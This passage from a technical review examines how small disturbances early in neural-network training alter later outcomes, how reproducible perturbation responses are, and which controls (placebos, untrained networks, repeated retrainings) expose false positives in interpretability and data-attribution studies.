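Liu and colleagues then tried to prevent the separation. They gave each checkpoint of an ordinary run a sensitivity score, based on how strongly a small weight change alters the training state in a single optimiser step. They acknowledge that this score is not a finite-time growth rate. They then repeated the run with damped updates during the high-scoring stages. A disturbance at step 2,000 now changed only 0.83 per cent of top predictions, and 88.3 per cent of generated texts stayed identical. But the final validation loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 12 per cent.

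Applying the same amount of damping at stages chosen by gradient size worked almost as well. It reduced changed predictions to 0.76 per cent at the same loss, although fewer generated texts stayed identical (about 80 per cent). Most of the benefit therefore came from the damping and little from the sensitivity score. A comparison with an undamped run with a lower learning rate and the same final loss would show whether damping does more than slow training.

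### Early instability in image classifiers

Kwok and colleagues mainly studied ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, over 25,000 training steps. To test whether two copies with weights w and w′ had ended in the same low-loss region, they measured the loss barrier on the straight line between them:

B = max over α of [L(αw + (1 − α)w′) − αL(w) − (1 − α)L(w′)], with α between 0 and 1.

In the earlier double-well example with a = −1, the minima at +1 and −1 have a loss of −0.25 and the midpoint has a loss of 0, so the barrier is 0.25.

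At initialisation, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to produce a barrier at the end of training. The same disturbances produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5 per cent of the way through, at about step 125. By the halfway point, it took a disturbance about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier. The learning rate fell steadily, so only about a quarter of its sum over training came in the second half, which may partly explain the later stability.

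Two networks can differ just because their neurons are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other, but reordering did not lower the barriers. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable without removing the barriers at initialisation. The effects of weight decay and batch size are less certain, because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on both.

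Later checkpoints are not always more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT language model on two reasoning tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, disturbed two image classifiers by only 10⁻⁷. For VGG-16, large barriers appeared only if the disturbance came before about iteration 2,500. For ResNet-20, the change came between about iterations 100 and 500. In undisturbed runs, they also tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example affects the output for another. The kernel changed rapidly before the same point and more slowly afterwards.

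Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this point marks a transition from chaotic to non-chaotic training. The kernel is useful evidence because it does not depend on a disturbance, but a gradual settling would also produce rapid early change followed by slower change. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kwok and colleagues tested whether the change is sharper in larger networks, so it could still be a smooth crossover.

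### What makes a window sensitive

For the small language model, the learning rate explains much of the pattern. The table lists, in order of learning rate, the high-scoring and low-scoring checkpoints that Liu and colleagues chose for each of three seeds. The learning rates follow from the published schedule, and the distances are medians over disturbances of the weights, m, and v.

| Seed | Step | Learning rate as a share of its peak | Update distance after 200 steps |
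|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.97 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 3,500 | 0.38 | 0.236 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.23 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.022 |

Across ten checkpoints of the first run, the final separation correlated at 0.984 with the learning rate and at 0.640 with the sensitivity score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that step size explains much of the response. They also report that the contrast between checkpoints persisted in a run with 0.8 times the learning rate. But scaling the whole schedule leaves the ratio between early and late learning rates unchanged, so this run does not test whether step size explains the contrast.

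A better comparison paired checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses. The median difference in update distance between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring checkpoint in each pair was only 0.003. Continuing from steps 2,000 and 4,000 at the same fixed learning rate would show directly how much of the original contrast depends on the checkpoint.

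The learning-rate schedule does not explain the early instability of the image classifiers. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, stability improved while the learning rate was still rising. Zhou and colleagues kept it constant until epoch 80, and iteration 2,500 falls in the seventh epoch if they used the common batch size of 128.

Changing the learning rate can abruptly switch a separation between the disturbed and undisturbed runs from growing to shrinking, depending on the curvature. Under plain gradient descent, a small separation along a direction with curvature k is multiplied by 1 − ηk at each step. With η = 0.1 and k = 25, the factor is −1.5, so the separation grows by half and changes sign at each step. Halving the learning rate makes the factor −0.25, and the separation shrinks. Negative curvature also causes growth. Flat directions leave the separation almost unchanged, although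 they can produce large susceptibilities under the local posterior.

This kind of amplification does not necessarily make the loss diverge. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* (Sun, Lao and colleagues, 2022) describes restrained instabilities, in which growing oscillations change the local curvature until they stop growing. Training can then continue to reduce the loss while it amplifies small differences.

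Liu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.216 between a measure of curvature and the final separation. Curvature could still be a cause, because AdamW gives each weight its own step size and growth in the separation depends on curvature multiplied by step size. Measuring the largest value of that product at each checkpoint would be a fairer test.

*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* also shows that sensitivity need not indicate anything unusual. In the small network it studied, training was fastest at about the learning rate where almost every set of initial weights became sensitive. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) describes this as strong instability coexisting with nearly optimal efficiency.

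Rounding differences can also make training runs diverge. Sun and colleagues multiplied the gradient by an odd number and divided the learning rate by the same number. These changes cancel mathematically but alter rounding in the last digit, and the resulting spread in test accuracy was comparable to the spread from random batches. They could eliminate the divergence by choosing a different learning rate, so the learning rate determined whether the rounding differences grew.

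The language models of Liu and colleagues do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a format in which neighbouring numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. A disturbance of 10⁻⁶ leaves most rounded weights unchanged but pushes a few over a rounding boundary to the neighbouring number. By a rough, illustrative calculation, the typical relative difference between the rounded weights is then about 6 × 10⁻⁵, sixty times the disturbance, before any training step. This difference grows with the square root of the disturbance, so a disturbance a hundred times larger makes it only ten times larger.

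Rounding could account for most of the separation between copies in the pilot experiment. Liu and colleagues trained most of OLMo-1B's weights with Muon, an optimiser that keeps one running average of gradients (the momentum). The table shows the distance between the copies' weights after 200 steps, relative to the size of the weights, in units of 10⁻⁴. The learning rates are based on the assumption that the schedule matched that of the main OLMo-1B run.

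| Step of disturbance | Average learning rate as a share of its peak | Weights disturbed by 10⁻⁶ | Weights disturbed by 10⁻⁵ | Weights disturbed by 10⁻⁴ | Momentum disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2–2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1–1.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.0 | 0.21–0.23 |

When only the momentum is disturbed, the copies start with identical weights but end about as far apart as they do after a small weight disturbance. The final separation therefore seems to combine a background that any disturbance triggers with the original disturbance, which is hardly amplified. At step 2,000, combining a background of 0.22 with a disturbance of 1.0 as independent errors gives 1.02, which matches the unrounded measurement. The same calculation gives 1.5 and 2.4 at the other two steps, which also match the table. The background is roughly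 proportional to the learning rate, as expected if the copies take slightly different steps at every iteration.

Repeating the pilot in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of this background comes from rounding. In the small model, the weights differed by about 40% of their own size 1,000 steps after a disturbance at step 2,000. This much larger separation probably does involve amplification.

The choice of distance measure can also change the conclusion. In the pilot, the distance between complete training states grew from 10⁻⁶ to 0.026 in the three steps after step 250, an exponential rate of 3.4 per step. The distance between the weights alone grew at an average rate of only 0.027 per step over 200 steps.

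Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image classifier after disturbing its weights by between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² of their initial scale. When the disturbance came at the start of fine-tuning, the final distance between the weights was 39.4 for the smallest disturbance and 40.4 for the largest, and the barrier was zero in both cases. A thousandfold larger disturbance therefore barely increased the final distance, and the networks remained in the same low-loss region despite that distance.

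Measures of predictions can lead to yet another conclusion. Summers and Dinneen trained classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then introduced random differences. Final accuracy varied nearly as much as when the differences were present from the start. Networks without a barrier between them can still classify individual images differently, so this result is compatible with the early change in barriers. Summers and Dinneen also continued the random differences through the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once. Reporting barriers, predictions and weight distances for the same pairs of networks would show when each kind of stability changes.

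### Sensitivity and structure

Even a large separation does not by itself identify a new circuit or phase. Kwok and colleagues found that networks were most sensitive at initialisation, before they had learned anything.

Copies can also diverge without learning different mechanisms. The induction circuit occupies different heads in networks trained from different seeds, so a small disturbance before it forms might change which heads it uses. The copies' weights would be far apart, possibly with a loss barrier between them, even though both had learned induction. Reordering could in principle reveal this, but Kwok and colleagues' algorithm found nothing to reorder in their BERT models and vision transformers. Conversely, if the data and the existing weights strongly determine when and where a circuit forms, both copies will form it together and show no unusual separation.

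A sudden response to a large disturbance is no easier to interpret. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) disrupted training by suddenly raising the learning rate, adding noise to the weights or reversing the gradients. In language models, the agreement between gradients from different batches collapsed immediately after each disruption. They interpret this as crossing a shared structural boundary, but the collapse could be a direct effect of the disruption. Evidence for a boundary would require disturbances of gradually increasing size, with recovery below some threshold and collapse above it.

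A more direct test would combine paired continuations with a measurement of a known circuit. In the three-million-weight language model, researchers could disturb copies before, during and after the period when induction heads form, hold the learning rate fixed, and record which heads perform induction in each copy. If training determines which heads form the circuit during the sensitive window, early disturbances should often change those heads and later ones should not. A disturbance aimed at a proposed mechanism, such as the weight-decay pulse described below, can test a more specific prediction than random noise can.

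## Control experiments that separate structure from noise and simple sensitivity

A checkpoint that responds strongly to a disturbance may be about to reorganise, but its response may also depend on which batches happen to follow. Kwok and colleagues removed every random difference between their copies, so their experiments do not measure this variation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) measured it directly, then tested whether a network's internal properties explain the reproducible part of the response.

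Truong's larger question is when two checkpoints from separate training runs are in the same state. For a given disturbance and length of further training, the paper treats them as equivalent if they respond alike. It approaches the question in five stages, starting with whether the response is reproducible.

### Repeating the same disturbance

The networks are one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs, using the same split in every run. Truong trained each network for 30,000 steps, and every run reached 100 per cent test accuracy. Each seed has two runs, one with a weight decay of 0.5 and one with 1.0. Because the two runs start from the same weights and use the same batches, Truong treats them as a single unit, a seed block, in all the statistics.

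Truong chose the checkpoints by a mechanical rule, so that their responses could not influence the choice. The rule covers only checkpoints from before test accuracy first reaches 95 per cent. It sorts them into a three-by-three grid by training loss and weight norm (the overall size of the weights), then takes from each run the checkpoint nearest the centre of each cell. Six cells had enough runs, and they contained 114 checkpoints from ten seed blocks that Truong had not used to develop the method.

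Truong trained two copies of each checkpoint on the same batches. One copy received a pulse of three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps before returning to the normal value, and the other was a control with no pulse. The response is the base-10 logarithm of the pulsed copy's test loss minus that of the control, measured at 500 steps, so a response of −0.3 means that the pulse halved the loss. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because at that point 61 per cent of checkpoints were still below 1 per cent accuracy and 14 per cent were already above 99 per cent. Truong repeated the comparison three times per checkpoint with different batches, for a total of 684 continuations. Repeated control runs from three checkpoints matched bit for bit, so the arithmetic added no noise.

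The pulse is too large for the experiment to measure a linear response. The extra decay alone would shrink the weights by about 33 per cent in the runs with a weight decay of 1.0 and by 18 per cent in the others. The experiment also does not test whether the variance between runs that Chen and colleagues measured equals a response to weight decay, because Truong analysed the test loss, not the sum of squared weights.

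Truong defines reproducibility as

ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation).

The first variance describes how much the response differs between checkpoints, after removing average differences between grid cells, weight-decay settings and runs. The other describes how much it differs between repetitions from the same checkpoint. At 500 steps,

ρ = 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.00945) = 0.934,

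with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.894 to 0.967. In terms of the test loss, a typical difference between checkpoints is a factor of 2.3, while a typical difference between repetitions is a factor of 1.25.

Reproducibility fell to 0.594 at 1,000 steps and 0.531 at 2,000. The differences between checkpoints kept growing, but the noise grew much faster, from 7 per cent of the checkpoint variance to 68 per cent at 1,000 steps and 88 per cent at 2,000. Almost half the variance in single continuations measured at 2,000 steps would therefore be noise. Averaging three continuations would raise the reproducible share to about 0.77.

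A reproducible response can occur without hidden structure. Some of these networks began to generalise within the 500 steps. If the pulse only moves the fall in test loss slightly earlier or later, the response will be large in networks whose test loss is falling steeply at step 500 and small in the others. This response would be reproducible, and the current test loss might be enough to predict it. The grid cannot exclude this explanation because it uses only weight norm and training loss.

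### Predicting the response within a run

Truong next calculated fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, in three families of five. The first family summarises the singular values of the weight matrices, the second the network's activity and outputs on a fixed set of held-out pairs, and the third the gradients and the optimiser's next step. Most of this information was already available from weight norm, training loss and test loss. A quadratic function of those three quantities, tested on a seed block excluded from the fit, predicted about 90 per cent of the variance of the median descriptor in each family. The angle between the gradient and the weights was the least predictable descriptor, at 52 per cent.

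Truong also measured the wave-like patterns known to solve modular addition, but left these descriptors out of the main set because they depend on knowing the solution. Weight norm and the two losses predicted them even better than they predicted the main set, at 94 per cent. So a measurement can track a real mechanism and still add little to what ordinary training curves show, if those curves include the test loss.

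The remainders left by the quadratic function still varied in a structured way, with about as much diversity as four or five independent quantities of equal strength. Truong subtracted each seed block's average from these remainders and from the corresponding remainders of the response, then used the first to predict the second. A linear model with a penalty on large coefficients predicted 9.5 to 17.5 per cent of the variance in seed blocks not used to fit it, depending on the penalty. Results this good were rare when Truong exchanged the responses between seed blocks (p between 0.0005 and 0.005).

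The descriptors therefore contain some information about the response that weight norm and loss lack, but most of the variance remains unexplained. Continuation noise must account for part of it, and for a larger share than in the original response, because removing the predictable part leaves the noise behind.

This analysis is less secure than the reproducibility measurement because it pools the ten fresh seed blocks with the five that Truong used to develop the method, and the choice of descriptors drew on the same data. Leaving out one seed block at a time does not correct for that.

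### Matching checkpoints from different runs

If the descriptors identify a training state, they should also help to find checkpoints in other runs that respond alike. Truong tested this by giving each checkpoint a set of possible partners from the same grid cell, all with a different seed and the other weight-decay setting. A baseline model used weight norm, the losses and their derivatives, and selected the partner with the most similar expected response. Adding three distances to this model, one for each family of descriptors, reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1 per cent.

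To find out where this gain came from, Truong constructed placebo descriptors. They keep the part of each descriptor that weight norm and loss predict, but take the remainder from a different seed block. Truong moved all fifteen remainders as a set, which preserves their relationships with one another and breaks only their connection with the response. Truong repeated the whole analysis with 100 placebos. Their median gain was 12.9 per cent, and 30 did at least as well as the real descriptors. The 95th percentile was 21.9 per cent, so the real gain is well within the range that placebos produce.

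Placebos probably help because they contain nonlinear functions of weight norm and loss, which let the model fit relationships that the baseline cannot. Truong tested this with artificial descriptors. When these depended on weight norm and loss in the same way as the real descriptors but were otherwise random, the median placebo gain was 11.4 per cent, compared with 11.0 for the real descriptors in the same test. With fifteen channels of pure noise, it was 3.1 per cent. Without a placebo, a researcher would have attributed the whole 16.1 per cent gain to the network's internal geometry, although descriptors whose extra information is scrambled typically produce about four-fifths of it.

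The artificial descriptors achieved a gain of only 5.1 per cent, which Truong takes as a sign that the real ones contain additional structure. This is weak evidence, because the 5.1 per cent comes from a single random draw, and scrambled versions of that draw had a median gain more than twice as high.

Information can be useful within each run but useless for comparing checkpoints between runs. Suppose the response equals a descriptor in run A and the descriptor minus 5 in run B. Within either run, a change in the descriptor perfectly predicts the change in the response. But when the descriptor is 3, the response is 3 in A and −2 in B. The checkpoint in B with a response of 3 has a descriptor of 8, and finding it from the descriptor requires knowing the offset between the runs.

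Different offsets could explain the failure, but so could the way the matching test measures distance. The linear model in the previous stage could weight each descriptor separately, whereas the matching test combined the five descriptors of a family into one distance. If only one of five equally variable descriptors carries information about the response, it contributes a fifth of the squared distance on average, and the other four can easily determine which checkpoint looks closest. Matching checkpoints by the linear model's predictions would show whether the failure comes from the change of run or from the distance measure.

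### What the positive control could detect

Truong's last stage adds a known signal to the descriptors to see whether the matching test would detect it. The signal is the part of the response that weight norm and loss do not predict, and its strength, α, is set relative to the residual variation in each descriptor. At α = 0.5 the gain was 17.6 per cent, and about 20 per cent of placebos did as well. At α = 1 the gain was 27.2 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of placebos matched it.

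Truong concludes that an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the negative result, but this holds only for strong signals. At α = 1 the added signal varies as much as the remainder, so if the two are unrelated, each of the fifteen descriptors correlates at about 0.71 with the response. Truong reports a detection threshold of 0.710 on the paper's own calibrated scale, where the signal already present in the real descriptors is 0.092. The test would therefore probably miss a signal that small, even if it carried over perfectly from run to run. Truong makes no claim about signals below the threshold.

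The high reproducibility at 500 steps is the study's strongest result because it comes from fresh runs and a design fixed in advance. The study is a single preprint that tests one task, one small architecture and one kind of disturbance. Truong notes that the reproducibility may depend on the unusually regular dynamics of grokking.

### Rescaling the weights

Truong's placebo preserves weight norm, among other quantities, because many internal measures change simply when the weights grow. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, tried to rule out this explanation by changing the scale of the weights. They studied networks that learn to generalise and then, after very long training, lose accuracy on held-out examples while keeping perfect accuracy on the training set. They call this decline anti-grokking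 and look for signs of it in the weights alone.

Their method shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, then calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. If the entries are independent with variance σ², the Marchenko–Pastur law states that in a large matrix almost all eigenvalues lie below

σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

Prakash and Martin count the eigenvalues clearly above this edge and call them correlation traps. They found none before or during grokking and several in most layers during the later decline, both in a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits and in a transformer trained on modular addition. The number of traps rose similarly in a language-model architecture trained on artificial facts.

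In the rescaling check, they altered the overall size of the weights at saved checkpoints of the digit network and counted again.

| Phase | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Average traps per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 49% | 17.5 | 0 |
| Grokking | 89% | 16.8 | 0 |
| Later decline | 62% | 27.6 | 4.6 |

The norm is still by far the highest in the only phase with traps, so this check does not separate the two explanations. A threshold on the norm, such as 20, would distinguish the averages just as well. Comparing checkpoints with equal norms from before and after the decline would be more informative.

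Prakash and Martin do not specify how they changed the scale. If they multiplied each matrix by a constant c, the count could not have changed, because the eigenvalues and the edge would both scale by c². Uniform growth is therefore not a plausible source of traps. Uneven growth is plausible, because shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so any outlier that survives it must come from unusually large entries. A standard result on random matrices implies that one entry about 14 times the typical size is enough to produce an outlier in a 200-by-200 layer, wherever the shuffle puts it. Prakash and Martin also attribute the traps to a small number of large weights, so the word "correlation" in the name is misleading.

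Weight decay reduced the average number of traps in the first layer from 7.5 to 2 and made the decline milder. This is not conclusive either, because weight decay also limits the size of the weights.

Intervening on the traps is more informative. Late in training, the digit network classified many images as a 5. Replacing one trap direction in the first layer with a random vector weakened this bias, so that direction affects the network's behaviour. However, replacing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or barely changed it, so traps are not simply damage that training has added to a good solution. Replacing equally strong directions that the method had not flagged would show whether traps have any special role.

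The missing control matters most for large models, where nobody can compare the number of traps with a known decline. Prakash and Martin found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but they present this as screening evidence that does not establish harmful overfitting.

### Training noise in data attribution

Researchers who trace a network's behaviour to individual training examples have studied retraining noise for longer. They usually define an example's influence as the change in a test loss when the network trains without it. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this change for every pairing of a training image with a test image in small datasets. They trained ten networks with each example and ten without it, and used the last five checkpoints of each network.

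The noise was larger than the effect for most pairs. The table gives the average p-value for the hypothesis that removing an example has no effect in a network with two convolutional layers.

| Source of randomness | Three classes of handwritten digits | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Different initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Different batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Initial weights therefore caused more variation than batches. When only the batches varied, the average for the digits rose to 0.370 in a network with one more layer and to 0.786 in a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues found that few pairs had a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attributions only for those pairs.

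The p-values are best read as a ranking. If removing an example had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5, so averages of 0.69 and 0.79 suggest that this test is not exact. The calculation also compares every network trained with an example to every network trained without it, even when their seeds differ, so differences between seeds count as noise even where a paired comparison would cancel them.

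*LoRIF* (2026) describes a paired experiment of this kind, with 2,550 training runs of the language model GPT2-small. Each of 50 seeds has one run on 1,024 text sequences and 50 runs with one sequence missing. All runs with the same seed share their initial weights and batches. Pairing reduces noise only while two runs stay similar, so averaging over many seeds is still necessary after they drift apart. Truong's copies also shared their batches, but their responses became much less reproducible between 500 and 2,000 steps.

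Another solution is to study only one training run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that changes in the training data are the only source of variation. They then calculate the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to the weight of each training example, through the whole of training. When they removed random sets of 1 per cent of an image classifier's training data, the predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test examples at once.

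These results show that the effect of data on a single run can be highly predictable even when differences between runs obscure it. They require a training procedure in which doubling a small change in the data roughly doubles the response. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures must be modified to behave this way, which is consistent with the saturated responses that Liu and colleagues found after tiny disturbances. A prediction for one seed may not hold for another.

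Averages over seeds can also hide effects. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the distribution of outcomes changes when a training example is removed. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs, an effect that comparing averages alone would have missed.

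Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, instead define influence by how easily one can tell networks trained with an example from networks trained without it. In a test on handwritten digits, they swapped two images in the training order and left the rest unchanged. Existing methods gave one of the images a much higher influence score when it came early.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimate the noise and correct for it. Let λ be the variance between retrainings on the same data divided by the variance between different training subsets. If each measurement averages R retrainings, then a method whose true correlation with the effect of the data is ρ will appear to have a correlation of

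ρ/√(1 + λ/R).

For an image classifier, λ was 3.43, so even a perfect method would appear to score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. Two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate λ and remove this bias.

Since λ compares noise with signal, 1/(1 + λ) gives the same measure of reproducibility that Truong uses. The table combines Truong's values for differences between checkpoints with Vary and colleagues' values for differences between training subsets.

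| Experiment | Noise relative to signal | Reproducibility of one run | Highest correlation visible with one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-decay pulse, 500 steps | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Weight-decay pulse, 1,000 steps | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Weight-decay pulse, 2,000 steps | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Sentence-pair classifier (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
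| Language model (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The same correction would help interpret the weak correlation that Baker and colleagues found between a token's susceptibility and the effect of ablating an attention head. Calculating the susceptibilities twice from independent chains would show how much of the disagreement between the two measures is noise, just as a second retraining does for data attribution.

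### Untrained networks and shuffled data

A pattern that also appears in a network with random weights is not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a general test, named after a brain-imaging demonstration that found apparent activity in a dead fish. A researcher applies an interpretability method to the trained network and to B networks with re-initialised weights, and records how well the resulting explanation fits in each case. If k of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

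(k + 1)/(B + 1).

At least 19 random networks are needed before this can be as low as 0.05.

*Perturbation* (2026) used untrained networks to check a method that records how the effect of a disturbance transfers from one item of text to another. An untrained network's transfer matrix can contain visible stripes, so looking at only one network could mislead. The study initialised the language model RoBERTa-large with seven seeds and compared all 21 pairs of matrices, using only items that share no tokens. The average correlation was no higher than chance. Randomly rearranging the columns produced a higher average in 72 per cent of trials, and rearranging all the entries gave nearly the same figure. The stripes in untrained networks therefore depend on the seed, which supports trusting only patterns that recur across seeds.

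For paired continuations, Kwok and colleagues effectively ran this control when they disturbed networks at initialisation and found the greatest sensitivity there.

Published susceptibility studies do not appear to include a response matrix from an untrained network as a control. An untrained network would be awkward to use because its weights are far from a minimum of the loss, so the sampler would tend to move downhill and the excess loss would mainly reflect the slope. A network trained on text with its tokens in random order would be a better control. It could learn how common each token is, but not where words end or how sequences repeat. If the first component of its response matrix still accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance, that component could not be evidence of word segmentation.

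Shuffling inputs can also show which information a trained network uses. Prakash and Martin randomly rearranged the pixels of each test image, which destroys the digit's shape but keeps the overall brightness. Late in training, the digit network still assigned most of these images to a few classes, especially 5. It did the same with random inputs that had the average brightness and contrast of real images. This is good evidence that its predictions had come to depend partly on the overall magnitude of the input. The finding does not rely on the trap count, so doubts about the scale of the weights do not affect it.

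### Common false positives

The table lists ways in which a method can report hidden structure where none exists, together with a control for each.

| Source of the false positive | Control that exposes it | Studies that applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Independent chains, other samplers, and networks with known answers | Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers on known answers; Baker and colleagues repeated their analysis in networks with other seeds |
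| Flat directions in the loss | Repeating the measurement with several spring strengths | No systematic test in the main susceptibility studies |
| Scale of the weights | Comparing checkpoints of equal norm, or including the norm in the baseline | Truong included the norm; Prakash and Martin rescaled the weights, but the norm still differed between phases |
| Mixture of runs before and after a change | Looking for two groups, and dividing the variance by the squared distance between them | Bi and colleagues looked for two groups but did not rescale the variance |
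| Saturated divergence | Disturbances of several sizes, measured before the separation levels off | Liu and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues varied the size, but mostly measured late |
| Projection | Checking the original dimensions, and comparing training paths with a random walk | Wang and colleagues checked responses without a projection; Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used random walks |
| Correlation with loss | A placebo that keeps the dependence on loss, with a positive control for sensitivity | Truong |
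| Randomness of training | Repeated continuations or retrainings, paired where possible | Truong; Nguyen and colleagues; Vary and colleagues; *LoRIF* |
| Patterns that exist without learning | Untrained networks, or networks trained on shuffled data | *Perturbation* used untrained networks; Kwok and colleagues disturbed networks at initialisation |
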